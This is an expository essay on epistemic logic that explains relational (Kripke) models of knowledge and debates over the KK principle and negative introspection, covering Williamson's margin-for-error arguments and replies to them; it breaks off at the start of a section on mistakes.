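# Modelling an agent's knowledge of its own knowledge: relational models, introspection, and acting on one's own epistemic state

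## How does a relational model represent an agent's knowledge of its own knowledge?

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), G. H. von Wright began its formal study in 1951, Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds, and most later work has built on Hintikka's approach. A possible world is a complete way that things might be, and information rules worlds out. The chapter *Epistemic Logic* of the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* gives the example of a crime with three suspects, a gardener, a butler and a cook. Once a credible witness places the gardener out of town, the investigators can discard every world in which the gardener is guilty. They do not yet know who did it, but they know that it was the butler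 or the cook, because that is true in all the remaining worlds.

What an agent knows can differ from one world to another, like other facts, so the same method covers knowledge about knowledge. An agent might know something and be unable to tell whether it knows it. Two principles would rule out this uncertainty. Positive introspection, also called the KK principle, is the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Negative introspection is the principle that if an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not. Philosophers dispute both, but the models can represent agents that satisfy these principles and agents that do not, and they show exactly what each principle requires.

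### Worlds and accessibility

A relational model (or Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke) consists of

- a non-empty set W of worlds;
- an accessibility relation R between worlds, where wRv means that nothing the agent knows at w rules out v;
- a record of which basic statements are true at which worlds.

The possibility set P(w) contains all the worlds accessible from w. Negation, "and" and "if" work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. The operator K, read "the agent knows that", has this truth condition:

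Kφ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world in P(w).

Kφ is therefore false at w if φ is false in even one world in P(w). The formula ¬Kφ ("not Kφ") does not imply that φ is true, although the English sentence "she doesn't know that it is raining" suggests that it is raining. If an agent's knowledge is always true, ¬Kφ holds whenever φ is false.

Since Kφ is a sentence with a truth value at each world, K can apply to it again. KKφ is true at w when Kφ is true at every v in P(w), which means that φ is true at every u in P(v) for each such v. These worlds u are the ones two steps from w along R. The agent knows that it does not know φ, written K¬Kφ, at w when every world in P(w) has an accessible world where φ is false.

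### A model with three worlds

Consider a model with three worlds, 1, 2 and 3, and one basic statement p, which is true at 1 and 2 and false at 3. In this model, P(1) = {1, 2}, P(2) = {2, 3} and P(3) = {3}. The truth condition for K then determines, at each world, whether any given statement about the agent's knowledge is true.

| World | P(w) | p | Kp | KKp | K¬Kp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | true | true | false | false |
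| 2 | {2, 3} | true | false | false | true |
| 3 | {3} | false | false | false | true |

At world 1 the agent knows p, because p is true at both worlds in P(1), 1 and 2. But it does not know that it knows p, because it cannot rule out world 2, where it does not know p. It does not know p there because P(2) contains world 3, where p is false.

At world 1, the agent has no doubt about p itself. Whether it knows p there depends only on the worlds one step away, and world 3 is two steps away.

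The accessibility relation here runs in one direction only, because the agent knows different things at different worlds. This can look odd if one thinks of accessible worlds as worlds the agent cannot tell apart. At world 3 the agent knows that p is false, which rules out world 2, but at world 2 it knows nothing that rules out world 3. Likewise, at world 2 the agent knows that it does not know p, which rules out world 1, where it does know p.

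### Introspection as a property of the relation

Whether an agent can be in this position depends on the shape of R. Three properties matter, and the proofs are short.

Suppose R is reflexive, so that every world is accessible from itself. If Kφ is true at w, then φ is true at every world in P(w), including w itself. The agent therefore knows only truths.

If R is transitive, so that wRv and vRu together imply wRu, then Kφ implies KKφ, a property called positive introspection. Suppose Kφ is true at w, and take any v in P(w) and any u in P(v). By transitivity, u is in P(w), so φ is true at u. Since this holds for every u in P(v), Kφ is true at v. Since that holds for every v in P(w), KKφ is true at w.

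Suppose R is Euclidean, so that wRv and wRu together imply vRu. Negative introspection then holds, meaning that K¬Kφ is true wherever Kφ is false. If Kφ is false at w, then φ is false at some u in P(w). Since u is accessible from every v in P(w), Kφ is false at every such v, so K¬Kφ is true at w.

The last two conditions are more intuitive in terms of possibility sets. Whenever v is in P(w), transitivity means that P(v) is a subset of P(w), and the Euclidean property means that P(w) is a subset of P(v). An agent with both kinds of introspection therefore has the same possibility set at every world it cannot rule out, so it is never uncertain about what that set is. In the three-world example, the agent at world 1 is uncertain about its possibility set, because the set is {1, 2} at one accessible world and {2, 3} at the other.

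Conversely, if R is not transitive, positive introspection fails for some φ. In that case there are worlds w, v and u with wRv and vRu but not wRu. If φ is true at exactly the worlds in P(w), the agent knows φ at w. But φ is false at u, so the agent does not know φ at v, and therefore does not know at w that it knows φ. The three-world example is this construction with w = 1, v = 2 and u = 3. A similar choice of φ gives a counterexample to truthfulness when reflexivity fails, and to negative introspection when the Euclidean property fails.

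These results concern what holds for every sentence, whatever its truth values at the worlds. A principle can still hold for a particular sentence in a model whose relation lacks the matching property. In the example, R is not Euclidean (2R3 and 2R2 hold, but 3R2 does not), but the last column of the table shows that wherever the agent does not know p, it knows that it does not. Negative introspection fails for ¬p instead. At world 2, ¬p is false, so the agent does not know it. But the agent cannot rule out world 3, where it does know ¬p, so at world 2 it does not know that it does not know ¬p.

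S4 is the logic of truthful knowledge with positive introspection, and its models have reflexive and transitive relations. S5 adds negative introspection. Truthfulness and negative introspection suffice for S5, because a relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is also symmetric and transitive. If wRv, then reflexivity gives wRw and the Euclidean property gives vRw, so the relation is symmetric. If wRv and vRu, then symmetry gives vRw and the Euclidean property applied at v gives wRu, so the relation is transitive. An agent that knows only truths and always knows when it does not know something therefore also knows when it does.

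An equivalence relation, which is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, divides W into separate cells, and P(w) is the cell that contains w. Such a model is called a partition model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zoe, who can hear the yard but not see it. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so Zoe can tell whether there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. Her four worlds fall into two cells, one with the hen and one without. If there is a hen and no dog, Zoe knows that there is a hen and knows that she knows it. She does not know that there is a dog, and she knows that she does not know it. Partition models are widespread in theoretical economics and computer science, where accessibility commonly means that the agent cannot distinguish two worlds. The three-world example is neither an S5 model nor an S4 model, because its relation is only reflexive.

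### Knowing every consequence

Whatever properties R has, an agent in a relational model knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If φ is true throughout P(w) and ψ follows logically from φ, then ψ is also true throughout P(w). The agent also knows every logical truth, since a logical truth holds at all worlds. This is called logical omniscience, and no human reasoner has it. Someone can know the axioms of a mathematical theory without knowing every theorem that follows from them.

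Hintikka saw the mismatch in 1962. He first proposed calling it "indefensible", rather than inconsistent, for a person who knows the axioms to deny a distant theorem. Later he allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent has failed to detect. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both proposals fail. Awareness logic instead counts something as explicit knowledge only if the agent's information implies it and the agent is aware of it.

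A less drastic remedy is to keep the formalism and interpret K more weakly. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* takes Kφ to mean that the agent implicitly knows φ, which is to say that φ follows from things the agent knows, whether or not the agent has noticed. K then describes the information the agent has, including everything that follows from it.

At world 1, the agent knows p without knowing that it knows p, even though it has drawn every conclusion its information allows. KKp does not follow from Kp by logic alone, and here the agent's information implies p but not that the agent knows p. This failure of introspection therefore cannot be explained by the agent not having thought about the matter.

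### Knowing the model

Reading KKp as self-knowledge also assumes that the agent knows φ whenever φ is true at all accessible worlds, which is the truth condition for K. Artemov (2016), in *Knowing the Model*, calls this assumption hidden and overlooked, and asks why truth at those worlds should be enough for knowledge. A sentence might be true at every world the agent considers possible even though the agent has no grounds to accept it or has never thought of it.

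His procedure reverses the usual order. He starts from a set of worlds, each a complete and consistent list of sentences, including sentences about what the agent knows. He then defines v as accessible from w when everything the agent knows at w is true at v. Applying the truth condition for K to this relation often does not recover the knowledge specified in the lists. The smallest counterexample has one world, at which p is true and the agent does not know p. That world is accessible from itself, so p is true at every accessible world. The truth condition therefore implies that the agent knows p, which contradicts the list.

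Artemov calls a set of worlds fully explanatory when the mismatch never arises, and he shows that the fully explanatory sets are exactly the relational models. With a single basic statement p and the logic S5, he finds just four possible worlds: the agent knows p; p is true but the agent does not know it; p is false but the agent does not know that; or the agent knows that p is false. Seven of the fifteen non-empty sets of these worlds are relational models. The other eight, including the set of the two worlds where p is true, are not.

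In one of his less abstract cases, Ann knows that a coin will land heads or tails. The stakes are so high that she ought to buy insurance before playing, but she has not considered this. A relational model of Ann must either leave the stakes out or include worlds where they are low, as if she had considered how high they were and could not settle the question. In a harder case, from mathematics, an agent knows the axioms of arithmetic but not some theorem that nobody has proved yet. To represent this ignorance, a relational model needs a world where the axioms are true and the theorem is false, but no such world is consistent.

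Artemov concludes informally that "Kripke models are epistemic models commonly known to all agents." An agent that knows which worlds are accessible and what is true at each can work out that φ holds at all of them, and so has a reason to accept φ. He does not propose abandoning relational models, and he proves that every set of worlds of his more general kind is part of some relational model. His point concerns how we may interpret these models, and it applies especially to nested K. Whether Kp is true at world 2 depends on which worlds are accessible from world 2. An agent that has knowledge about Kp must therefore have some grasp of the accessibility relation, that is, of what it would know in each world.

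Liu (2013), in *What Epistemic Models Cannot Be*, describes an S4 model with two worlds, ω₁ and ω₂. The agent's possibility set is {ω₁, ω₂} at ω₁ and {ω₂} at ω₂, and p is true only at ω₁, so at ω₁ the agent does not know p. But suppose the agent knows which possibility set it has at each world, and also knows that its current set is {ω₁, ω₂}. It can then infer by reflection alone that it is in ω₁ and that p is true, which contradicts the model. The same argument applies to the three-world example, since its three possibility sets all differ.

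Liu concludes that an agent that satisfies S4 but not S5 cannot know its own epistemic structure, meaning the full list of its possibility sets. But the argument also assumes that the agent knows which of those sets is its current one, and the three-world example gives a reason to drop that assumption rather than deny that the agent knows the list. The list is the same at every world, so the agent at world 1 has no uncertainty about it, while the current set varies among the worlds the agent cannot rule out. We can therefore consistently treat the agent as knowing the full list but not which set is current, and "knowing the model" need not mean more than this when R is not an equivalence relation.

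### Changing the model: public announcements

To represent an event that changes what an agent knows, logicians use an update operation, a rule that turns one relational model into another. The basic case is the public announcement, which is truthful and which everyone accepts. *Logics of Public Communications* (Plaza 1989) introduced it to treat puzzles in which people learn from each other's statements. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), announcing a sentence φ deletes every world where φ is false, together with all accessibility links to and from those worlds. The remaining worlds keep their basic facts and their links to each other. The formula [φ!]ψ means that if φ is true, then ψ is true after φ is announced. The truth of φ is the announcement's precondition, the condition that must hold for the announcement to be possible.

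Announcing p in the three-world example removes world 3, leaving P(1) = {1, 2} and P(2) = {2}. At world 2 the agent learns p. At world 1 it already knew p, but did not know that it knew p. It now knows p at both remaining worlds, so at world 1 it has learned that it knows p.

The new relation is also transitive. An announcement does not always make a relation transitive, but it never destroys reflexivity, transitivity or the Euclidean property, because deleting worlds does not remove any links between the remaining worlds. An S5 agent is therefore still an S5 agent after any truthful announcement.

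An announcement of φ does not always leave the agent knowing φ. The sentence "p, and the agent does not know p", called a Moore sentence after the philosopher G. E. Moore, is true only at world 2 in the example. Announcing it deletes worlds 1 and 3. The agent then knows p at world 2, the only world left, so the sentence has become false. Plaza gives a two-agent example in which the true sentence "agent 1 knows that agent 2 does not know whether p" becomes false once someone announces it.

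One can also announce a sentence that is wholly about the agent's knowledge, such as Kp. Kp is true only at world 1, so announcing it there deletes worlds 2 and 3. The agent comes to know that it knows p, but only because an outside source has told it so. *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models* (Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada, 2019) studies introspection operations, which aim at the same kind of knowledge without any message. These operations keep all the worlds and change the accessibility relation.

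## Does an agent that knows something know that it knows it?

At world 1 of the three-world example, the agent knows p without knowing that it knows p. The definition of a relational model allows this, but that doesn't show that anyone could really be in that position. Defenders of the KK principle argue that whatever gives a person knowledge of p also enables them to know that they know p. Critics argue that an agent that cannot tell similar situations apart cannot always tell whether it knows p.

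### Hintikka's defence

Hintikka defended KK in *Knowledge and Belief* and clarified his argument in 1970. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs the argument in terms of conclusive evidence, which is evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give the person who has it a reason to stop believing p. The argument assumes that knowing p requires conclusive evidence. If someone's evidence for p left open that they do not know p, further inquiry could reveal that they do not know it. That would give them a reason to stop believing p, because people should not believe what they do not know, so their evidence would not be conclusive. Anyone with conclusive evidence for p can therefore rule out that they do not know p, and is able to know that they know it.

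The doubtful step is from what the evidence leaves open to what inquiry could reveal. At world 1, the agent's information leaves open world 2, where it does not know p. But the agent does know p at world 1, so no inquiry there could reveal that it doesn't. Inquiry could reveal this only at world 2, where the agent can't lose knowledge of p because it doesn't have it.

Hintikka claimed KK only for this demanding notion of knowledge. He thought many philosophers used the notion, but he did not recommend it. He argued that conclusive evidence makes further inquiry pointless, and that philosophers and scientists should instead look for evidence that encourages inquiry.

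The restriction protected him from objections about knowledge in the everyday sense. E. J. Lemmon described a person who cannot answer a question at first but recalls the answer later. If the person knew the answer all along, for a while they knew it without knowing that they did. Arthur Danto objected that someone can know p without having the concept of knowledge, which they would need to know that they know p. This seems to be true of young children and animals. A defender of KK can restrict it to the stronger notion of knowledge, or weaken it so that someone who knows p need only be in a position to know that they know it. These objections concern memory and concepts, which are not involved in the failure of KK at world 1.

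KK also bears on the dispute between internalists and externalists about knowledge. Internalists hold that people can find out by introspection and reflection whether their true beliefs meet the further conditions for knowledge. Externalists deny this. According to reliabilism, an externalist theory, knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process, and the believer may not know how reliable the process is. It is natural for internalists to accept KK and for externalists to reject it, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither side has to. The most influential argument against KK assumes a broadly externalist view of knowledge, and so do several recent replies to it.

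### The margin-for-error argument

The argument comes from Timothy Williamson's book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). A short-sighted man, Mr Magoo, looks at a distant tree and judges its height. He can rule out some heights, but he cannot tell apart heights that differ by an inch. Égré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, sets out four premises, the first two of which hold for every whole number i:

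- If Magoo knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall (the margin premise).
- Magoo knows that the margin premise is true.
- If Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it (KK).
- Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows (closure).

In other words, the margin premise says that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, Magoo does not know that it is not i inches tall. Williamson supports it with the idea that knowledge is reliable, so someone who knows p must avoid believing it falsely in sufficiently similar cases. Suppose the tree is 50 inches tall and Magoo judges that it is not 49. He could easily have made the same judgement about a 49-inch tree, and been wrong. The second premise holds if Magoo has thought about the limits of his eyesight.

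The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose Magoo knows that the tree is not i inches tall.
2. By KK, he knows that he knows this.
3. By the second premise, he also knows that if he knows this, the tree is not i + 1 inches tall.
4. What he knows according to lines 2 and 3 implies that the tree is not i + 1 inches tall.
5. By closure, he knows that the tree is not i + 1 inches tall.

Line 5 has the same form as line 1, so the argument can be repeated with i + 1 in place of i. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, so he knows that it is not 1 inch tall, then that it is not 2 inches tall, and so on. If the tree is in fact 50 inches tall, then after fifty rounds Magoo knows that it is not 50 inches tall, which is impossible because only truths can be known. Williamson concludes that KK is false. Without KK, line 2 does not follow, so the argument cannot proceed from one height to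 the next.

Williamson uses a similar argument against what he calls luminosity. A condition is luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. His example is a person who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly until they feel hot at noon, and attends throughout to how cold they feel. If the person knows at one moment that they feel cold, then by the reliability requirement they still feel cold a millisecond later. If feeling cold is luminous, they know that they feel cold whenever they do. Together these claims imply, falsely, that the person still feels cold at noon. Williamson concludes that no condition that people can gain or lose gradually is luminous. Knowing p seems to be such a condition, and KK would make it luminous.

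### A model of the tree

A relational model shows how much is lost with each additional K. Let the worlds be the possible heights of the tree in whole inches, and let one height be accessible from another when they differ by at most 5. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, since 45 is accessible from 50 and 40 is accessible from 45, but 40 is not accessible from 50. If the tree is in fact 50 inches tall, the strongest lower bounds are these:

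| Number of K's | What the agent knows at that order |
|---|---|
| 1 | the tree is at least 45 inches tall |
| 2 | the tree is at least 40 inches tall |
| 3 | the tree is at least 35 inches tall |
| n (up to 10) | the tree is at least 50 − 5n inches tall |

When the tree is 50 inches tall, the agent knows that it is at least 45 inches tall, because P(50) runs from 45 to 55. But the agent does not know that it knows this, because for all it knows the height is 45, and at 45 it could not rule out 40. It does know that it knows the tree is at least 40 inches tall, because it would know this at every height from 45 to 55. Each further "knows that" lowers the bound by another five inches, so the bound reaches zero at the tenth. There is no positive height such that the agent knows the tree is at least that tall, knows that it knows this, and so on without end.

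The agent knows every consequence of what it knows, so bad reasoning does not explain why it lacks this knowledge. Ignorance of its own limits does not explain it either, because the margin premise is true at every world in the model, so the agent knows the premise, knows that it knows it, and so on.

The tree model may not describe inexact knowledge correctly. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, object that people sometimes know that they do not know a particular exact claim, and that standard models leave little or no room for this. In the tree model, when the true height is 50, the agent knows that it has not ruled out 50, but it does not know this about any other height. For example, it has not ruled out 51, but for all it knows the true height is 45, in which case it would have ruled out 51.

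Limits on repeated self-knowledge may also explain the paradox of the surprise examination. A teacher announces a surprise examination for the coming term. Her pupils reason that it cannot take place on the last day, since they would know the day before that it was coming. They then exclude the second-to-last day in the same way, and eventually every day of the term. Each step back relies on their knowing that the previous step works, so the whole argument requires many levels of knowledge about their own knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a solution on which the pupils cannot reach enough of these levels. This fits the impression that the reasoning is convincing for the last day and gets worse with every day it excludes.

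### The unmarked clock

Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* proves that KK fails in a large class of richer models. This answers a defender of KK who could object that the principle fails in models like the one above only because they are so simple. Suppose an observer looks from a distance at a round clock face with one hand and no marks. In the simplest model, the worlds are the positions of the hand, and the positions accessible from each one form an arc of fixed length centred on it. KK fails here as it does for the tree. But this model is unrealistic, partly because the arc has the same length at every world. The observer therefore knows exactly how good its eyesight is, which real observers do not.

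The richer models allow worlds to differ in other ways, for example in how well the observer sees, and accessibility need not be symmetric. Williamson's main conditions are these:

- For every rotation of the clock face, each world has a counterpart that is just like it except for the rotation, and moving from worlds to their counterparts preserves accessibility.
- Among worlds that differ only by rotation, if one is accessible from w, so is any other that is at least as close to w.
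- At some realistic world z, the observer can rule out at least one position of the hand.
- At z, the observer cannot rule out some world that differs from z only by a slight rotation.

The proof builds a chain of worlds starting at z, each reached from the one before by the same rotation of the hand. The rotation is small enough for the observer at z to miss, but n repetitions take the hand to a position the observer at z can rule out. The world one rotation away is accessible from z. Since rotating preserves accessibility, each later world is accessible from the one before it. If accessibility were transitive, the last world would be accessible from z, and the observer at z could not rule out the hand's position there. So accessibility is not transitive.

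The chain also shows that KK fails at z itself, not only at some remote and unusual world. At z the observer knows that the hand is not in the excluded position. But the chain reaches a world where the hand is in that position, so putting "the observer knows" in front of this fact n times gives a statement that is false at z. Somewhere between one and n repetitions, adding one more "the observer knows" must therefore turn a statement that is true at z into a false one.

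Williamson also shows that his conditions add no general principle about knowledge to the most elementary epistemic logic. He starts with any set of worlds with a reflexive accessibility relation and pairs each world with each position of a clock hand. One pair is accessible from another when both of its parts are accessible from the corresponding parts of the other. The paired worlds satisfy all the conditions, and any formula that could fail in the original structure can also fail in the new one.

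Keeping KK requires rejecting at least one condition. Rejecting the third amounts to scepticism about perception. Rejecting the fourth gives the observer unlimited powers of discrimination, at least among worlds that differ only by rotation. Williamson calls rejecting the symmetry ad hoc. His objection is persuasive for eyesight but less so for a digital display, whose rounding points give some values a special status.

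### Rejecting the margin premise

Several replies deny that knowledge always needs a margin. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's case for margins fails when the relevant quantity has the same value in all close cases. If the tree could not easily have had a different height, there may be no close case in which Magoo judges falsely that it is not 49 inches tall. De Florio and Fano (2020), in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge*, claim that Williamson's argument does not work in science, where researchers measure the experimental error and so control the zone in which they cannot know.

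Others reject the reliability requirement behind the premise. Neta and Rohrbaugh describe a person drinking pure water next to someone who has just won a lottery. The neighbour almost lost, and if she had, she would have added a tasteless poison to the water. The drinker could easily have been wrong that the water was pure, but Neta and Rohrbaugh hold that the drinker still knows it.

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend KK with a more general theory, on which knowledge is information that a person's internal state carries. Suppose that, under normal conditions, an observer is in state S only when the tree is between 45 and 55 inches tall. In those conditions, S carries the information that the height is in this range, and the observer can know that it is. The connection between S and the range is necessary, so its necessity is also necessary. S therefore also carries the information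 that the observer knows the height is in this range, and KK follows. On the simplest version of the theory, an observer in abnormal conditions knows nothing, so KK holds trivially there.

This account conflicts with the margin premise. If the tree is exactly 45 inches tall and conditions are normal, the observer in state S knows that it is not 44 inches tall, although the difference is only an inch. The drawback is a sharp cutoff between the heights the observer can rule out and those the observer cannot.

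Williamson makes two objections to the account. First, what is normal can change, and something can be normal without it being normal that it is normal. When it had only recently become normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. If "normally" does not imply "normally normally", in the way that "necessarily" implies "necessarily necessarily", the argument for KK has a gap.

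The second objection uses the clock. Being in the same internal state is a transitive relation, and Williamson proves that a transitive relation that respects the clock's symmetry allows only two possibilities among worlds that differ only by rotation. Either the observer is in the same state wherever the hand points, and so learns nothing by looking at the clock, or even the slightest rotation puts it in a different state. The account needs the second option, and it also implies that observers can know which state they are in. Williamson thinks this assumes the perfect self-knowledge that a theory should explain. For example, a person's bodily state fixes their exact blood pressure, but they still have to measure it to know what it is.

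Das and Salow (2018) defend KK by arguing, roughly, that someone who knows X can use that knowledge as a basis for believing that they know X. A belief on this basis is bound to be true, so it amounts to knowledge. They judge how reliable a belief is by comparing it with possible beliefs that have the same basis. Having the same basis is again a transitive relation, so in the clock case the comparison includes either every rotation or none. Williamson replies that neither is right, since the comparison should include a rotation of 1 degree but not one of 180 degrees. He proposes comparing beliefs with similar bases, and similarity is not transitive. An observer who knows X may then have very similar counterparts who do not, so the argument for KK no longer works.

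### What people can say

Another kind of evidence for KK is that some assertions sound wrong. It is odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is", and one explanation is that people should assert only what they know. Nobody can know that the whole sentence is true, because knowing the first half makes the second half false. It is also odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is". KK allows the same explanation, since someone who knew that it was raining would also know that they knew it, which would make the second half false.

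In the three-world example, where KK fails, the agent knows p at world 1. It also knows that it does not know that it knows p, since KKp is false at both worlds accessible from world 1. It therefore knows the conjunction "p, but I don't know that I know p", and the rule about assertion does not forbid asserting it.

In a related argument, Dorst (*Abominable KK Failures*) claims that whenever KK fails, people can know and assert some conditional of the form "If I don't know it, p", although such conditionals are clearly unacceptable. Suppose the agent at world 1 considers only the accessible worlds where it does not know p. World 2 is the only such world, and p is true there, so on a simple account of conditionals the agent can conclude that if it does not know p, p is true. According to Dorst's abstract, critics who deny that anyone can know such a conditional must give up other plausible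 claims, such as the claim that knowledge and belief can be in harmony.

These arguments support keeping KK, but they leave open which premise of the margin-for-error argument to reject instead. The argument from assertion also doesn't fully establish KK. San points out in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* that "p, but I don't know that I know p" is unknowable if someone who knows p can never rule out that they know that they know it, which is a weaker condition than KK.

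### Seeing and reflecting

The margin-for-error argument uses a single notion of knowledge. Égré, developing earlier work with Jérôme Dokic, distinguishes what Magoo knows by sight from what he knows by reflection. Magoo knows by reflection, not by sight, that his eyesight has a margin for error and that he knows something by sight. If he knows by sight that the tree is not i inches tall, he knows by reflection that he knows this by sight, and can infer that the tree is not i + 1 inches tall. The argument then stops, because the next step would require him to know this conclusion by sight.

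But even one round of reflection can give an agent too much knowledge. Suppose the tree is 50 inches tall, and Magoo knows by sight only that its height is between 45 and 55 inches. Suppose he also knows by reflection that his eyesight never rules out a height within 5 inches of the true one. He has ruled out 44, so the tree must be at least 50 inches tall, and he has ruled out 56, so it must be at most 50. Magoo has therefore worked out the exact height. We can avoid this result only if his knowledge of his margin of error, or of what he knows by sight, is inexact too.

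Bonnay and Égré (2006), in *A Non-Standard Semantics for Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*, keep one operator K and change its truth condition. In their centred semantics, sentences are true or false at pairs of worlds (w, v), where w is the agent's original situation and v is the world under consideration. The truth of a basic statement depends only on v. The clause for K is:

Kφ is true at (w, v) exactly when φ is true at (w, u) for every u in P(w).

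A sentence is true at w when it is true at (w, w). The clause for K refers to P(w), not P(v), so every K is evaluated over the worlds accessible from w. Worlds that are only reachable in two steps therefore don't affect whether a sentence is true at w, however many K's it contains.

In the three-world example, KKp is now true at world 1. To evaluate it, we check Kp at the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2). In both cases the relevant worlds are 1 and 2, and p is true at both. At world 2 the agent does not know ¬p, and it now knows that it does not know this. Both introspection principles hold in every model, even though the relation need not be transitive or Euclidean. Bonnay and Égré prove that the resulting logic is K45, which has both principles but does not require that what is known be true. For models with a fixed margin, such as the tree model, the logic is S5. An agent looking at the 50-inch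 tree knows that the tree is between 45 and 55 inches tall, knows that it knows this, and so on at every order.

A drawback is that the agent no longer knows its own margin of error. The conditional "if the agent knows that the tree is not 44 inches tall, then it is not 45 inches tall" is true at every height in the tree model. When the tree is 50 inches tall, the agent knows this conditional only if it is true at every pair (50, u) with u between 45 and 55. At (50, 45) the tree is 45 inches tall, but the agent still counts as knowing that it is not 44, because evaluation returns to P(50), which excludes 44. So the conditional is false at this pair, and the agent does not know it. In *Margins for error in context*, Bonnay and Égré (2008) acknowledge that the agent lacks systematic knowledge of its margin of error under their semantics, and they introduce an "actually" operator to stay closer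 to Williamson's premises.

Centred semantics may also assume more self-knowledge than it appears to. In *Vagueness and Introspection*, Bonnay and Égré show that centred semantics is equivalent to the standard semantics on a larger model, where each world combines an objective value with the agent's subjective estimate of it. The larger model's accessibility relation is transitive and Euclidean. The agent is uncertain about the height of the tree but never about its own estimate. People can also be unsure how things look to them, so Williamson's objection to the information account applies here too.

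Bonnay and Égré leave the question of which semantics is more realistic to psychology, and they offer a compromise. Each step along the accessibility relation uses up one of n tokens, and when none are left, evaluation returns to worlds it could already reach. One token gives centred semantics, and an unlimited supply gives the standard semantics. With two tokens, knowing something does not guarantee knowing that one knows it, but knowing that one knows it guarantees every higher order of knowledge.

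### When self-knowledge is only possible

Someone who rejects KK might still think that anyone who knows something could know that they know it. Poor eyesight and missing concepts are not necessary features of the world, so there may be possible situations without these obstacles. San studies this idea in a paper from 2023, using ◇ for "possibly":

- weak positive introspection: Kφ → ◇KKφ;
- weak negative introspection: ¬Kφ → ◇K¬Kφ.

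He proves that the two together imply both full introspection principles. Mφ is short for ¬K¬φ and means that, for all the agent knows, φ is true. The main step is to prove φ → KKMφ. If this fails, the sentence χ, "φ and not KKMφ", is true.

1. Since χ is true, the agent does not know that it is false. This gives Mχ.
2. By weak negative introspection, ◇KMχ.
3. By weak positive introspection, used twice, ◇◇◇KKKMχ.
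4. Since χ is a conjunction, it follows that KKKMφ and KKKM¬KKMφ are possible together.
5. M¬KKMφ is equivalent to ¬KKKMφ, so the second of these says KKK¬KKKMφ. Knowledge is true, so this implies ¬KKKMφ, which contradicts the first.

No contradiction is possible, so φ → KKMφ holds for every φ. Since whatever is known is true, φ → KMφ also holds. Replacing φ by ¬φ and contraposing gives MKφ → φ, so KKMKφ implies KKφ. Substituting Kφ for φ in φ → KKMφ shows that Kφ implies KKMKφ. Therefore Kφ implies KKφ, which is the KK principle.

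To derive negative introspection, suppose the agent does not know φ, or M¬φ. Applying φ → KMφ to M¬φ gives KMM¬φ. KK lets us shorten MM to M, which gives KM¬φ. This means the agent knows that it does not know φ.

The theorem resembles an older one by Frederic Fitch and Alonzo Church, on which every truth would be known if every truth could be known, because nobody could know a truth of the form "φ, and nobody knows φ". San's principles concern only truths about what the agent knows or does not know, but a suitably chosen sentence again makes it possible to derive actual knowledge from possible knowledge.

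Neither weak principle implies its full version on its own. A critic of KK can therefore consistently accept weak positive introspection, but a new form of the margin-for-error argument applies to that principle too. Suppose the agent knows that a tree is not 1 inch tall, and knows that for all it knows the tree is 100 inches tall. If it knows the margin premise at a high enough order, it can work out that it lacks hundredth-order knowledge that the tree is not 1 inch tall. So it knows the sentence "the tree is not 1 inch tall, and I lack hundredth-order knowledge of this". Applying weak positive introspection ninety-nine times shows that the agent could have hundredth-order knowledge of this whole sentence. But then it would both have and lack hundredth-order knowledge that the tree is not 1 inch tall. A defender of the weak principle can reply that the agent could know its margin at such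 a high order but does not. In the tree model, however, the agent does have this knowledge.

The theorem also poses a problem for some arguments for KK. Greco argues that a principle of this kind explains how people achieve common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. San gives the example of a team that must enter the same code at several terminals to deactivate a bomb. Everyone enters the code if headquarters sends it over an open channel, but nobody does if each member receives it privately and assumes that the others have not. For two people in symmetrical positions, weak positive introspection explains why the open channel works. I know the code, so I can know that I know it, and by symmetry you can know that I know it too.

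But headquarters might instead tell everyone over the open channel that an earlier code was unreliable. The team now needs common knowledge that nobody knows the code, and the parallel explanation requires weak negative introspection. The argument from assertion has a parallel too. Weak negative introspection would explain why it is odd to decline to say whether it is raining and then add, "For all I know, I know that it is." Anyone who accepts both explanations is committed to full negative introspection, which almost all epistemologists reject. Defenders of KK therefore have to explain why their arguments do not also support the weak negative principle.

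San also applies the theorem to introspection, modelled as a procedure that searches a store of everything the agent knows for any given sentence and always reports whether the sentence is there. If the reports were always correct and the agent could always come to know their content, both weak principles would hold, and so would both full ones. So if an agent lacks either kind of full introspection but its introspection always gives an answer, some of the answers must be wrong or impossible for the agent to come to know.

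## Can an agent know what it does not know?

People often know that they do not know something. Someone who has not seen a weather forecast, for example, usually knows that they do not know whether it will rain tomorrow. Negative introspection is the much stronger claim that whenever people do not know something, they know that they do not know it. Few epistemologists accept this claim, even among those who accept KK. People who are mistaken about something, or who have never thought about it, seem to be counterexamples.

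### Mistakes

If an agent knows only truths and has negative introspection, then the following holds for every sentence φ:

φ → K¬K¬φ.

To see why, suppose φ is true. Since the agent knows only truths, it does not know ¬φ. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know ¬φ.

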